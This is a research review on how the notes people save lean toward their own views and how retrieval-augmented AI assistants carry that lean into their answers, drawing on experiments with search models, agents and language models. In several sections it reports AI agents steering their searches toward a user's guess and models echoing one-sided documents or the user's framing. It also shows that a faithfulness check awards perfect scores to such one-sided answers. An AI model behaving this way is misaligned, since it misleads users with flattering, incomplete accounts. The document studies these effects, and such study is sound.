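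The experiments estimate only the last fraction in the formula. A person's surroundings can also work against their preference. If the same teacher moved to a school that was proud of its homework policy, her new colleagues might send her mostly articles in favour of homework, which could cancel out the effect of her own preference.

People rarely see only views they agree with. In *A Turn Toward Avoidance?*, Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2011) analysed national telephone surveys of Americans from 2004 to 2008. People who used more political sources that agreed with them also tended to use more sources that didn't. A heavy reader may therefore have plenty of opposing material to save, but the surveys don't show whether she would save it.

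### From reading to keeping

Research on how people store and find their own material, known as personal information management, suggests that they often save things casually. Marshall and Bly (2005), in *Saving and Using Encountered Information*, interviewed 20 people at home and at work about the clippings they kept. They saved interesting things they happened to come across, and rarely read in order to find something to clip. People can find an article interesting without agreeing with it, but they may well find it interesting because it supports an argument they favour.

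People also save things for others. In Marshall and Bly's *Sharing Encountered Information* (2004), sharing was a significant use of clippings. If the teacher clipped an article for a friend who likes homework, it would look like any other article in her library, and the assistant would search it too.

A library doesn't contain everything its owner chose to keep. Jones, Bruce and Dumais (2001), in *Keeping Found Things Found on the Web*, watched people email web addresses to themselves, print pages, save them to disk and paste links into documents. Few used bookmarks much. Current tools make saving easier, but a user may still have half her material in email, where the assistant can't read it. If she emails opposing articles to colleagues to argue about them and saves the ones she agrees with to her library, the library will hold a larger share of agreeing articles than she actually read.

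None of these studies measured whether people agreed with the material they saved. The nearest evidence comes from social media and an experiment with headlines, and it suggests that whether people favor material they agree with depends heavily on the kind of choice they are making.

In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site and ran four studies on it, one in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. Participants spent two minutes with a feed of 100 or 120 political posts, evenly split between left and right. The feed showed only the first 100 or so characters of each post, and participants could click "Read more", like the post or share it.

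Political views made little difference to what people opened. A participant one standard deviation further to the right had about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one. For likes and shares, the odds were about 90% higher, and in the most representative American sample they more than tripled. These figures compare people with different politics, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.92 from the meta-analysis. The short previews may have hidden some posts' political leaning, and the researchers say clearer political signals on real sites could make people's reading more selective.

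Saving a post is usually private, like opening it, but it is also a deliberate decision that the post is worth something, like liking it. Popular Science's *How to save all the cool posts you find on social media* points out that people once used public likes on Twitter to save posts for later, which could make it look as if they agreed with those posts. A private bookmark avoids this, so likes are a poor substitute for data on saving.

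Hart and colleagues found a larger preference for agreement when participants' views or choices were anonymous (0.45) than when they were not (0.32), though the difference disappeared once they allowed for other factors. This gives no reason to assume that private choices are more balanced.

The experiment closest to saving for later is Noh's *Expressive News Preferences* (2026), in which 1,280 Americans selected headlines about gun control. Participants who didn't expect to read the full articles chose significantly more headlines that agreed with their views than those who did. Asking participants to imagine that their choices were public or private made no significant difference to this effect. Noh interprets the extra agreement as a way of expressing political identity when the choice has no downside.

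Someone who clips an article with only a vague plan to read it is in a similar position. An article that nobody opens ordinarily has little influence, but an assistant can retrieve and quote it from a library of saved notes, so the least considered choices count as much as the rest. The participants in the experiment were not building a collection to use later, though, and a person who expects to rely on her notes might choose more carefully.

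### Reasons to keep opposing material

Some people save articles to argue with them. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* reports that people often expose themselves to information that opposes their views, examine it carefully and remember it fairly well. According to PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed*, researchers used Facebook advertisements to show political posts to liberals and conservatives, and found that people engaged more with posts they opposed. This seems to conflict with the findings on likes and shares in Barrie and colleagues' studies, but outrage may lead people to engage with a post in ways that don't express approval.

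Someone who saves opposing articles to rebut them could have equal numbers on each side but much weaker articles on the opposing side. Hart and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people chose more opposing information when they thought it would be easy to refute. If the teacher saves the best studies against homework and the silliest opinion columns in favour of it, counting the articles on each side would not reveal the problem, and her assistant would have only poor material to make the case for homework.

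The project someone is working on can make their saved notes more balanced or more one-sided. A student writing a literature review needs studies on all sides, and so does someone preparing for a debate. But a teacher writing a proposal to abolish homework needs supporting evidence. In the meta-analysis, the preference for agreeing material was strongest when that material was more useful (0.54, the highest value in the table). An assistant may later use the teacher's folder to answer a general question about homework, long after she has forgotten why she collected the material.

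Surprise is another plausible reason to save something, and a result that contradicts a reader's expectations is often surprising. There is little direct evidence that people save things for this reason. Earlier reviewers argued that people prefer unfamiliar information, but Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was about the same for new and familiar material. Material can be new without being surprising, and a striking result that supports the reader's own view is surprising too.

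### What two to one can stand for

No published study appears to have measured whether the items in real note collections or bookmarks support, oppose or are neutral on claims their owners have views about. Abrams, Baecker and Chignell (1998) collected nearly the right data for *Information Archiving with Bookmarks*. They surveyed 322 web users and analysed the bookmark archives of 50, but they did so to learn why people made bookmarks and how they organised them.

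A study of stance would need people's opinions on a set of questions, the contents of their libraries and a log of what they opened but didn't save. Comparing the opened articles with a broad sample of what had been published would show how much of the lean was already present in what people opened. Some ChatGPT users have donated their histories to such projects, which suggests that some people would share this data, although private notes may be harder to ask for.

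Until someone does this, two to one is a reasonable assumption for a worked example in which a person already has an opinion and chooses from a balanced supply. It isn't an estimate of how far real libraries lean, because the real preference when saving could be weaker, and a person's surroundings could make their library much more lopsided or more balanced.

Even a weak preference could matter in a large library. If people favored findings they agreed with by 1.2 to 1, 60 findings saved from evenly split research would include about 33 on their side and 27 on the other. Under the same assumptions about evidence as in the teacher's example, a reader who took those findings at face value would end up with odds of 64 to 1 in favor of the side with 33.

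The average is also a poor guide to any particular user. In Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, a group of committed smokers preferred agreeing information by 3.32 standard deviations, while a group whose views had just received support preferred opposing information by 1.50.

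## Does the search step narrow the material further?

The search step can narrow the material further because most assistants pass only a few passages to the model. If most of a user's notes take one side, those passages may leave out the other. The wording of the question also affects which passages the search selects, and people tend to word questions in line with what they already believe.

### Five passages out of fifteen

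The teacher's library holds 10 findings for her claim that homework does little for young children, and 5 against. Suppose that each finding is one passage, that all 15 match her question about equally well, and that the model gets five of them, in effect at random. The probability that exactly $k$ of the five oppose her claim is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{10}{5-k}}{\binom{15}{5}}$$

On average, 1.7 of the five passages oppose it, the same one-third share as in the library. But the model gets at most one opposing passage in 43% of draws, including 8% where it gets none. Opposing passages are the majority in only 17% of draws.

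A random short list therefore adds no bias on average, but any single answer depends on which passages happen to be picked, and with this library they usually favor the teacher's view. If all five passages support her, the assistant can truthfully write that every source it found agrees. She would have trouble noticing the problem because asking the same question again normally returns the same five passages.

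The risk rises steeply as the library becomes more lopsided. If she had saved 40 supporting findings and the same 5 opposing ones, 54% of draws would contain no opposing passage.

### How beliefs get into a question

Search ranks passages higher when they are phrased like the question, so the results aren't a random sample. Passages describing harm are likely to score better against "Why is homework bad for young children?" than against "How does homework help young children?", though both questions are about the same subject. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based search also favours passages that repeat the question's words. In a personal library, this probably helps the teacher's own notes, because she wrote them in the same vocabulary she uses for her questions.

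The best evidence that people's searches follow their beliefs comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025). Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including the health effects of caffeine and the future of gas prices, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. On every topic, the terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24.

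Those correlations are weak, partly because most people typed neutral terms. The share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. The link was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. People can apparently slant a search without meaning to, since only 8% of this group said they had picked their term to confirm a belief, and the correlation was still 0.31 with that 8% excluded.

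To test whether this slant changes what people conclude, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people a search term, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", to run on Google. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. After the search, their beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy).

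A follow-up with 251 people tested whether the caffeine difference arose because the phrase itself influenced people or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The researchers told participants they were seeing the results for "benefits", "risks" or both, but showed everyone the same page from the balanced search. Beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups. A sample of this size could miss a small priming effect, but one as large as the original caffeine difference, 1.08 standard deviations, would have been hard to miss.

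In a further study, 674 people typed their own terms about a food or drink into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it returned Google results for either the item's health benefits or its health risks. People who saw the "benefits" results viewed the item more favourably afterwards, averaging 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw the "risks" results. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, so they seem not to have noticed the slant.

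The pattern was similar when 774 people read answers from the 2022–23 version of ChatGPT instead of Google results. Beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The paper gives only 0.1 for caffeine, but this is probably a misprint, because it also reports that difference as highly significant, which is unlikely for such a small effect with only about 190 people per topic. The answers did mention the opposing view, but Urminsky says in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that it came as a caveat after several paragraphs on the side the user had asked about, and wasn't enough to balance them.

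The search instructions also affected behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those told to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks.

These experiments mostly assign people opposite terms, which shows that wording can matter but overstates its usual effect. A study of 751 people gives a better estimate. Everyone rated caffeine and wrote a search term, then half searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 of a point afterwards, compared with 0.55 for the balanced term. The effect of prior belief on the wording of the search, and of that wording on later belief, accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64. Broadening the search made a real difference, but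 with either term, people's later beliefs mostly reflected their earlier ones.

### From the web to a library

In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, Urminsky also explains why small changes in wording matter so much in web searches. Caffeine's benefits and risks are covered on separate pages, sometimes within the same website. A slanted question brings up one set of pages, while a neutral question about health effects brings up a mix.

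A library of 15 findings has less room for separate groups of one-sided material, but the software can create them when it splits documents into passages. A balanced review of homework research might have one passage on its benefits and another on its harms. If the teacher asks why homework is harmful, the assistant may retrieve only the second, even though she saved the whole review. Highlights are even more prone to this problem because the surrounding text may never have been saved.

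A web search can also turn up corrections that the user never saved, which a search of a private library can't. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, a 2021 study of misinformation, searching online reduced false beliefs on average, whatever goal the researchers gave people. The largest reduction came among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it. This suggests that slanted searching doesn't always entrench people's beliefs. A likely explanation is that the corrections were easy to find, even for people looking for something else.

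### Do embeddings respond to stance?

When a question presupposes an answer, a search might rank passages that share the presupposition higher. In an early demonstration, Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, used opposing statements as search queries, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and its reverse. With every search model they tested on Wikipedia, the top five results shifted towards the statement entered. They called this "retriever sycophancy", though it requires only similarity between texts, not a tendency to please.

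The models Chen and Choi tested also had trouble covering both sides of an ordinary question. The best top-five lists covered every perspective on only about 40% of questions. The web collection they searched usually did contain every perspective, because the pooled top 100 results from several models covered them all on 89% of questions.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested newer models and measured the size of the effect more carefully. They assembled about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about the stories. Both questions in a pair took the same angle, but one was worded as a left-leaning reader might ask it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. For example, one asked how a higher minimum wage would benefit low-income workers,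 and its partner asked how it would reduce jobs and hurt small businesses.

The researchers scored each list of results by

$$\text{lean}=\frac{\text{right-leaning articles}-\text{left-leaning articles}}{\text{articles in the list}}$$

and compared the scores of the two questions. The gap could run from −2 to +2, where +2 would mean that each question retrieved only articles from its own side. All six search methods leaned towards the question's side, but the gaps were only 0.023 to 0.045. For a list of ten articles, the larger figure amounts to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in about every fourth or fifth list.

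The gaps were larger, at 0.069 to 0.195, for about 2,550 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted only articles that two AI judges rated relevant. When they applied the same filter to the paired questions, those gaps rose to between 0.06 and 0.09. The rest may arise because real people choose different subjects and angles as well as different words. The lean also appeared in lists of five articles, about as many as an assistant might use.

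Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the lean. Tang and colleagues scored how partisan each question's words were and adjusted for this statistically. The gaps for paired questions stayed about the same. For the Reddit questions, the adjustment left no significant gap for two of the five embedding models, but the other three still leaned.

The study measures an article's political leaning, which only roughly indicates its stance on a particular claim. For example, a right-leaning article can contain evidence for a higher minimum wage. The effect could be larger when a question is about a specific claim and the passages being searched plainly affirm or deny it. Nobody seems to have measured this on personal notes.

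Embedding models also have a bias that is unrelated to the user. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of passages that answered the same factual question in the same words except for the answer. All eight tended to rank a passage higher the more strongly the model's training favoured its answer over the alternative, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations were weaker but still positive when the passage with the expected answer was about a different relationship.

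The tests used short, artificial sentences with one-word answers, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to disputes like the one over homework. If it does, the search could favour either side. An embedding model whose training text mostly described homework as useful might rank the teacher's opposing findings higher and partly offset the slant in her question.

### Asking for the other side

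If embeddings respond only weakly to stance, they may be poor at finding opposing views on request. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. Even with the strongest of the three, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Removing the word that specified the side, such as "supporting", barely changed the similarity scores.

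A common way to improve search results is to add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together. This only lowered the error rate to 38.5%. Training the embedding model on examples of the task cut the error rate to 2%, but it also raised off-topic results from 5.6% to 12.9% on another set of arguments.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the teacher. If the arguments in the test were evenly balanced, an error rate near 40% means the model favoured the requested side by about 1.5 to 1. The largest Reddit gap that Tang and colleagues found corresponds to about 1.2 to 1, if it is split evenly between the two sides and centrist articles are ignored. The table applies both ratios to the teacher's library of 10 supporting and 5 opposing findings.

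| Pull towards supporting passages | No opposing passage in five | At most one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 43% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 12% | 51% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 17% | 61% |

When the search modestly favours passages on her side, one-sided lists become noticeably more common. Favouring opposing passages to the same degree helps her much less, because there are fewer of them to find. If she asks for evidence against her view and the search favours opposing passages by 1.5 to 1, she can expect about 2.0 of them in a list of five, compared with 1.7 from a random draw.

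### Loading the whole library

The simplest way to avoid a short list is to give the model everything. Some products already seem to do this with small collections, and 15 findings would easily fit. Even just a longer list would help a lot. If the model received ten of the 15 passages at random, the chance of it seeing no opposing finding would fall from 8% to about 0.03%.

But giving the model the whole library doesn't make the evidence more balanced, and it could make the answer more confident. A random list of five most often has three findings for the teacher's claim and two against. By the earlier calculation, someone who took that list at face value would reach odds of 2 to 1, compared with 32 to 1 for the whole library. The teacher would get a more consistent answer, but it would reflect her saving habits more strongly.

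A question's wording can still affect the answer when the search step is removed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions phrased to agree with the correct answer, contradict it or stay neutral. Across models and datasets, answers were correct most often with the agreeing phrasing and least often with the contradictory phrasing. A misleading question often outweighed helpful documents given to the model.

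Full access does seem to remove one weakness, the model's sensitivity to what it sees first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models conflicting documents about invented people and events. When the models had to search, putting a document with the wrong answer at the top of the first page made them more likely to adopt that answer. The increase was between about 8 and 66 percentage points for the nine models with clear results. When the models received all the evidence in full, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one of the ten, at 7.5 points. But the full set was only five documents of a sentence or two each, so the result is weak evidence about prompts containing hundreds of saved articles.

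### Letting an agent search again

Many personal libraries are too large to load in full. An agent, a model that chooses its own searches and decides what to open, can search them several times. Later searches could find notes on the side the first one missed, but only if they look beyond what the question assumes. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which covers four major platforms, found that agents' queries become increasingly specific. If the teacher's question presupposes that homework is harmful, more specific searches might only return more detail about the harm.

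Xiao and Yu tested something close to this. They gave each agent a question with a known answer and a collection of 19 to 29 short documents. The agent could search or open a document, up to eight actions in total. The documents supporting the right and wrong answers were evenly balanced. In some trials, the user added a wrong guess and said, "I'm not sure — can you check?" The researchers recorded whether evidence against the guess appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it and whether the final answer was right.

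The nine models with usable results behaved very differently:

| Model | Fall in trials where opposing evidence appeared | Fall in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 points | 43.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 points | 42 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 points | 34 points |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 0.5 points | 15 to 22 points |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | none detected | none detected |

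The search became narrower with the two GPT models. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to put the user's guess into its queries, and the search tool matched words, so documents naming the guess ranked higher. The narrowing may reflect the wording of the queries as much as any tendency to confirm the guess. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but opened it much less often. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku generally opened it and still gave more wrong answers, so their errors came mostly from how they used the evidence. The three models at the bottom of the table searched properly even when they were given the user's guess.

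An agent's earlier searches can also discourage it from trying a new approach. In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unsuccessful searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy than after an equally long record of neutral searches. The drop was about 4 to 17 points for seven of them and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. An agent that has already run several searches on the harms of homework might be similarly slow to look for benefits, although the test used factual puzzles, not disputed opinions.

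Unlike the teacher's assistant, the agents in these experiments always had a collection with enough evidence to reach the right answer. With enough searching, an agent limited to her library could find all 5 of the opposing findings in it, but not the 45 she never saved.

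## Does the model pass the lean of its sources into the answer?

When the documents given to a model favour one side of a contested question, its answers tend to favour that side about as strongly, at least when the model must rely on the documents alone. The usual test of such answers doesn't detect this lean, because it only checks whether the documents support each statement.

### A perfect score for a one-sided answer

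Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced what has become a standard measure of faithfulness. A language model breaks the answer into short statements, then judges whether the retrieved documents support each one. The score is

$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of statements in the answer and $|V|$ is the number that the documents support. In a test based on 50 Wikipedia pages, the score picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, since one answer in each pair came from a model that had read the page and the other from a model that hadn't.

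Suppose the teacher believes homework does little for young children. She asks whether it helps them, and the search returns three findings that support her view and two that oppose it. The assistant writes three statements, one for each supporting finding. All three come from the passages, so the answer scores 3/3 = 1, even though it leaves out both opposing findings. An answer that reported all five would also score 1.

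If the search had returned only the three supporting findings, the measure would penalise a more balanced answer. If the assistant added "Other studies have found small benefits" from its training, the score would fall to 3/4 because no passage supports that statement.

Ragas also measures whether an answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question. A one-sided answer can score well on both measures.

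Perfect faithfulness scores can be rare for reasons unrelated to balance. In the small pilot *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Ragas scored 20 answers below 1, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the documents and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It would presumably also lower the score for a warning such as "these are only the articles you saved", since none of the articles contains that statement.

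### Adding accurate documents to one side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how a collection's make-up affects answers. The study used 210 contested questions on 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control over the counter. Its collection of about 52,000 documents covered every topic, with 738 documents in favour and 740 against across all topics combined.

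The researchers then made versions of the collection with two, four, five or seven extra documents per topic, all accurate and all on the same side. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 extra documents and, after resolving disagreements, concluded that the sources supported every claim in them and that each document was clearly one-sided.

For each question, the search passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an answer of three to five sentences. A second model, GPT-5-mini, classified the answer's stance as supporting, neutral or opposing. The stance score is

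$$s=\frac{\text{supporting answers}-\text{opposing answers}}{\text{all classified answers}}$$

and runs from −1, where every answer opposes the claim, to +1, where every answer supports it. Refusals and blocked answers don't count. With the original collection, the score was +0.043.

| Added documents as a share of those on the topic | Score when they support the claim | Score when they oppose it |
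|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The more documents the researchers added on one side, the further the answers moved towards that side. The smallest shift, from +0.043 to +0.115, is uncertain because the researchers tested each score against 0 rather than against the original score. At the highest share of added documents, the score moved by about a third of a point in either direction, which is equivalent to a third of the answers moving one step, for example from neutral to supporting.

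Only a few added documents were needed to do this. At the highest share, added documents made up on average only 1.7 of the five that reached the model when they supported the claim, and 1.4 when they opposed it.

By a rough calculation, the answers leaned about as much as the documents did. The calculation assumes that the other documents in each list of five were evenly split, so that the added ones account for the whole lean. The documents' lean, on the same scale as the answers, was then 1.7/5, or about +0.35, in one direction and 1.4/5, or about −0.28, in the other. The answers scored +0.373 and −0.325.

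The mix of supporting and opposing documents was also close to the teacher's. If 1.7 supporting documents were added and the rest were evenly split, the model would have read about 3.4 documents for the claim and 1.6 against, or roughly two to one. The ratio would be higher if some of the rest were neutral.

Sycophancy can't explain these results, because the prompt contained nothing about the user or her opinions. The wording of the questions can't explain the gap between the two columns either, because both used the same questions.

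### How far this applies to saved notes

The prompt probably strengthened the effect, because it required the model to answer from the documents alone and told it not to refuse or complain that they were insufficient. A model that could draw on its training, or comment on the quality of its evidence, might have leaned less. The requirement is fairly realistic for an assistant that keeps strictly to the user's notes, such as Amazon's, but Gemini Notebook can decline to answer when its sources lack the information.

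The added documents were also unusually uniform. A language model wrote them, and all were 45 to 82 words long, while the human-written documents were up to 361 words long. The experiment used one search model, one source of questions and only English. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to test a way of rebalancing the retrieved documents, which removed most of the lean. A warning in the prompt alone removed much less.

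No one appears to have published a test like this on real personal libraries. The effect could well be larger there, because a user may have saved four articles on a subject, all on one side, whereas Yang and colleagues started with about 35 documents per topic, split almost evenly overall. A library also contains the user's own notes, and it is unclear whether a model would treat them as less reliable than published sources.

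The same stance score would work for such a test. Researchers could swap the libraries of volunteers who disagree about a set of questions, and run the test with and without the owners' own notes to separate the effect of those notes.

### Four more models

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, using the highest share of added documents. The last column below shows the difference between the two scores, which measures how strongly each model responded to the change in its documents.

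| Model | Added documents support the claim | Added documents oppose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

Gemma, an open model from Google, shifted with the added documents about half as much as most of the other models, mainly because it moved so little towards the opposing side. The researchers don't explain why. Refusals and blocked answers are too few to explain it, since they removed only nine of Gemma's 210 answers when the documents opposed the claim. Even if all nine had opposed the claim, the score would have been about −0.13. A general tendency to support claims doesn't explain it well either, because Gemma also had the lowest score when the documents supported the claim.

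Gemma's result suggests that how much of the sources' lean reaches the answer depends partly on the model, even when the documents and instructions stay the same. But this is one unusual result, and it doesn't show that Gemma would keep the lean in the teacher's own library out of its answers.

### Balanced sources, unbalanced answers

A model can also introduce a lean of its own by choosing which facts to include. Lai, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) with 1,907 questions about the news. Each question came with three articles on the same events, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Each article contained enough information for a complete answer.

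The researchers first had a model answer every question from each article separately and split these answers into about 71,400 facts. Using other models, they identified about 5,200 "slanted" facts, which appeared in only one of the three accounts and could sway a reader's view of the events. They then gave models all three articles together and recorded which slanted facts appeared in the answer.

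All five models in the main experiment reproduced more slanted facts from some political sides than from others. Six newer and larger models were no less biased, although the side they favoured most varied between generations. Even a balanced library could therefore produce a one-sided answer. In the teacher's case, the model's bias might add to the lean of her library or partly cancel it.

The size of this effect is hard to measure because people often disagree about which facts are slanted. The five annotators who checked a sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the result again shows that a model can choose facts unevenly even when every one of them comes from the articles, which a check for faithfulness would miss.

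### When a document contradicts the model's training

Experiments with simple facts suggest that current models rarely use what they learned in training to correct a document they are given, unless something prompts them to. A one-sided set of articles on homework may therefore lead to a one-sided answer, even if the model's training covered much of the research. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and placed a one-sentence document asserting a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

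Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to keep. But in another version of the test, the prompt included the model's earlier answer before the document, and GPT-5.5 still followed the document on 98% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Models followed the document less often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. In that setup, Claude followed the document 85.1% of the time overall and 71.7% of the time for the most popular subjects, and the figures for GPT-5.5 were similar. An assistant that searches the user's notes before it answers normally has no earlier answer of its own in the conversation.

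Instructions had a larger effect than anything else in the study. In a smaller test with 100 questions, all five models followed the document almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 50.6% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

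Older studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answers when a passage contradicts them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept them about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference mainly to the documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, which could leave clues that something was wrong, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments don't test it directly. If it is right, saved articles should be persuasive, because people write them to be coherent.

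Longer and more convincing passages may also be harder to ignore on request. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and disregard the supplied passage. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

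GPT-5.5 may have done much better in Jeripity Venkata's test because it is a newer model or because the warning was clearer. But that test also used documents only one sentence long, which are less like what people save than the passages in Sun and colleagues' test.

The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also worked imperfectly. When Sun and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, the model's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its trained knowledge. That knowledge can therefore influence an answer even when an assistant is told to use only the user's sources. This might help the teacher if her notes contain an obvious error, but it is less likely to help with accurate articles that omit half the research, because nothing in them looks wrong.

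In some of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the model had to give both its own answer and the one in the passage. Repeating the passage reduced errors overall, but the remaining errors disproportionately favoured whichever answer appeared more often. A personal library can easily contain such repetition because it may hold the same study in several forms.

All these experiments used questions with two conflicting answers. Articles on homework can be one-sided without contradicting anything the model learned. To balance them, the model would have to add the missing evidence, which requires it to have learned that evidence and to recall it while answering.

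A model may not know the other side of a dispute when the subject is obscure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 little-known facts about which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer without any documents. The best one gave both accounts on only 52.4% of the questions and gave just one on nearly all the others. Models probably know both sides of a widespread debate, such as the one over homework, but a user who collects articles on a narrow specialism can rely less on the model to know the side those articles leave out.

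### Documents that aren't evidence on the question

Models can also pick up a lean from documents that have no bearing on the right answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used questions such as who the secretary was, given that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting. The right answer is "unknown", because the description doesn't identify the secretary.

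The researchers gave models ten sentences retrieved from a collection of stereotypes, such as the claim that women can't drive. They then measured bias as

$$100\times\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}-\text{counter-stereotyped answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

On questions about gender, the bias score rose in all 16 models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had almost no measurable bias of its own but acquired some from its documents, with its score rising from about −0.5 to 12.2. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from 2.1 to 9.7. Sentences expressing the reverse stereotypes lowered the score in 13 of the 16 models.

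On average across several models, the documents had much less influence when the description gave enough information to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues also trained three models on examples of less biased replies about gender. This reduced but didn't eliminate the effect of the stereotyped sentences. In one model, the score fell only from 24.0 to 21.7.

Most of these models are now old, and a stereotype is not the same as a view on homework. Still, the result suggests a risk when a library contains strong opinions and little evidence. If the teacher asks whether reading logs help and none of her articles covers the question, the search may return her note that "homework is mostly busywork". Without better evidence, the model could base its answer on that note.

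Long documents may have a more general influence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to take sides on 51 political issues, such as gun control and abortion. The models then read books and other political texts, up to 80,000 words at a time, and answered the same questions again. The share of answers that changed sides ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. Some changes may have been random, but overall the models moved towards the politics of what they had read.

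The models changed less when they did their own web research on similar topics, switching sides in 1.7% to 10.8% of answers. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. If length explains the difference, loading a user's entire library into the prompt could influence a model more than giving it five passages. In a separate test, longer readings produced more changes when the texts were conservative. With progressive texts, most of the change came early, perhaps because the models already leaned that way and had less room to move.

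To find out what caused the changes, the researchers removed the sentences most closely related to each question, from 10 to 200 at a time, and tested two models again. The number of changed answers didn't consistently fall. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information on a topic.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows, since 200 sentences are only a small part of an 80,000-word book. The researchers also acknowledge that their method of finding related sentences could miss relevant ones. But if the conclusion is right, a library of articles criticising schools could affect an answer about homework even if few of them mention homework.

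### The cost of training for faithfulness

Training a model to stick to its documents should reduce invented facts, but it probably also makes the model pass on more of the documents' lean. Yang and colleagues argue that the more faithfully a model follows the retrieved material, the more likely that material's mix of stances is to appear in the answer.

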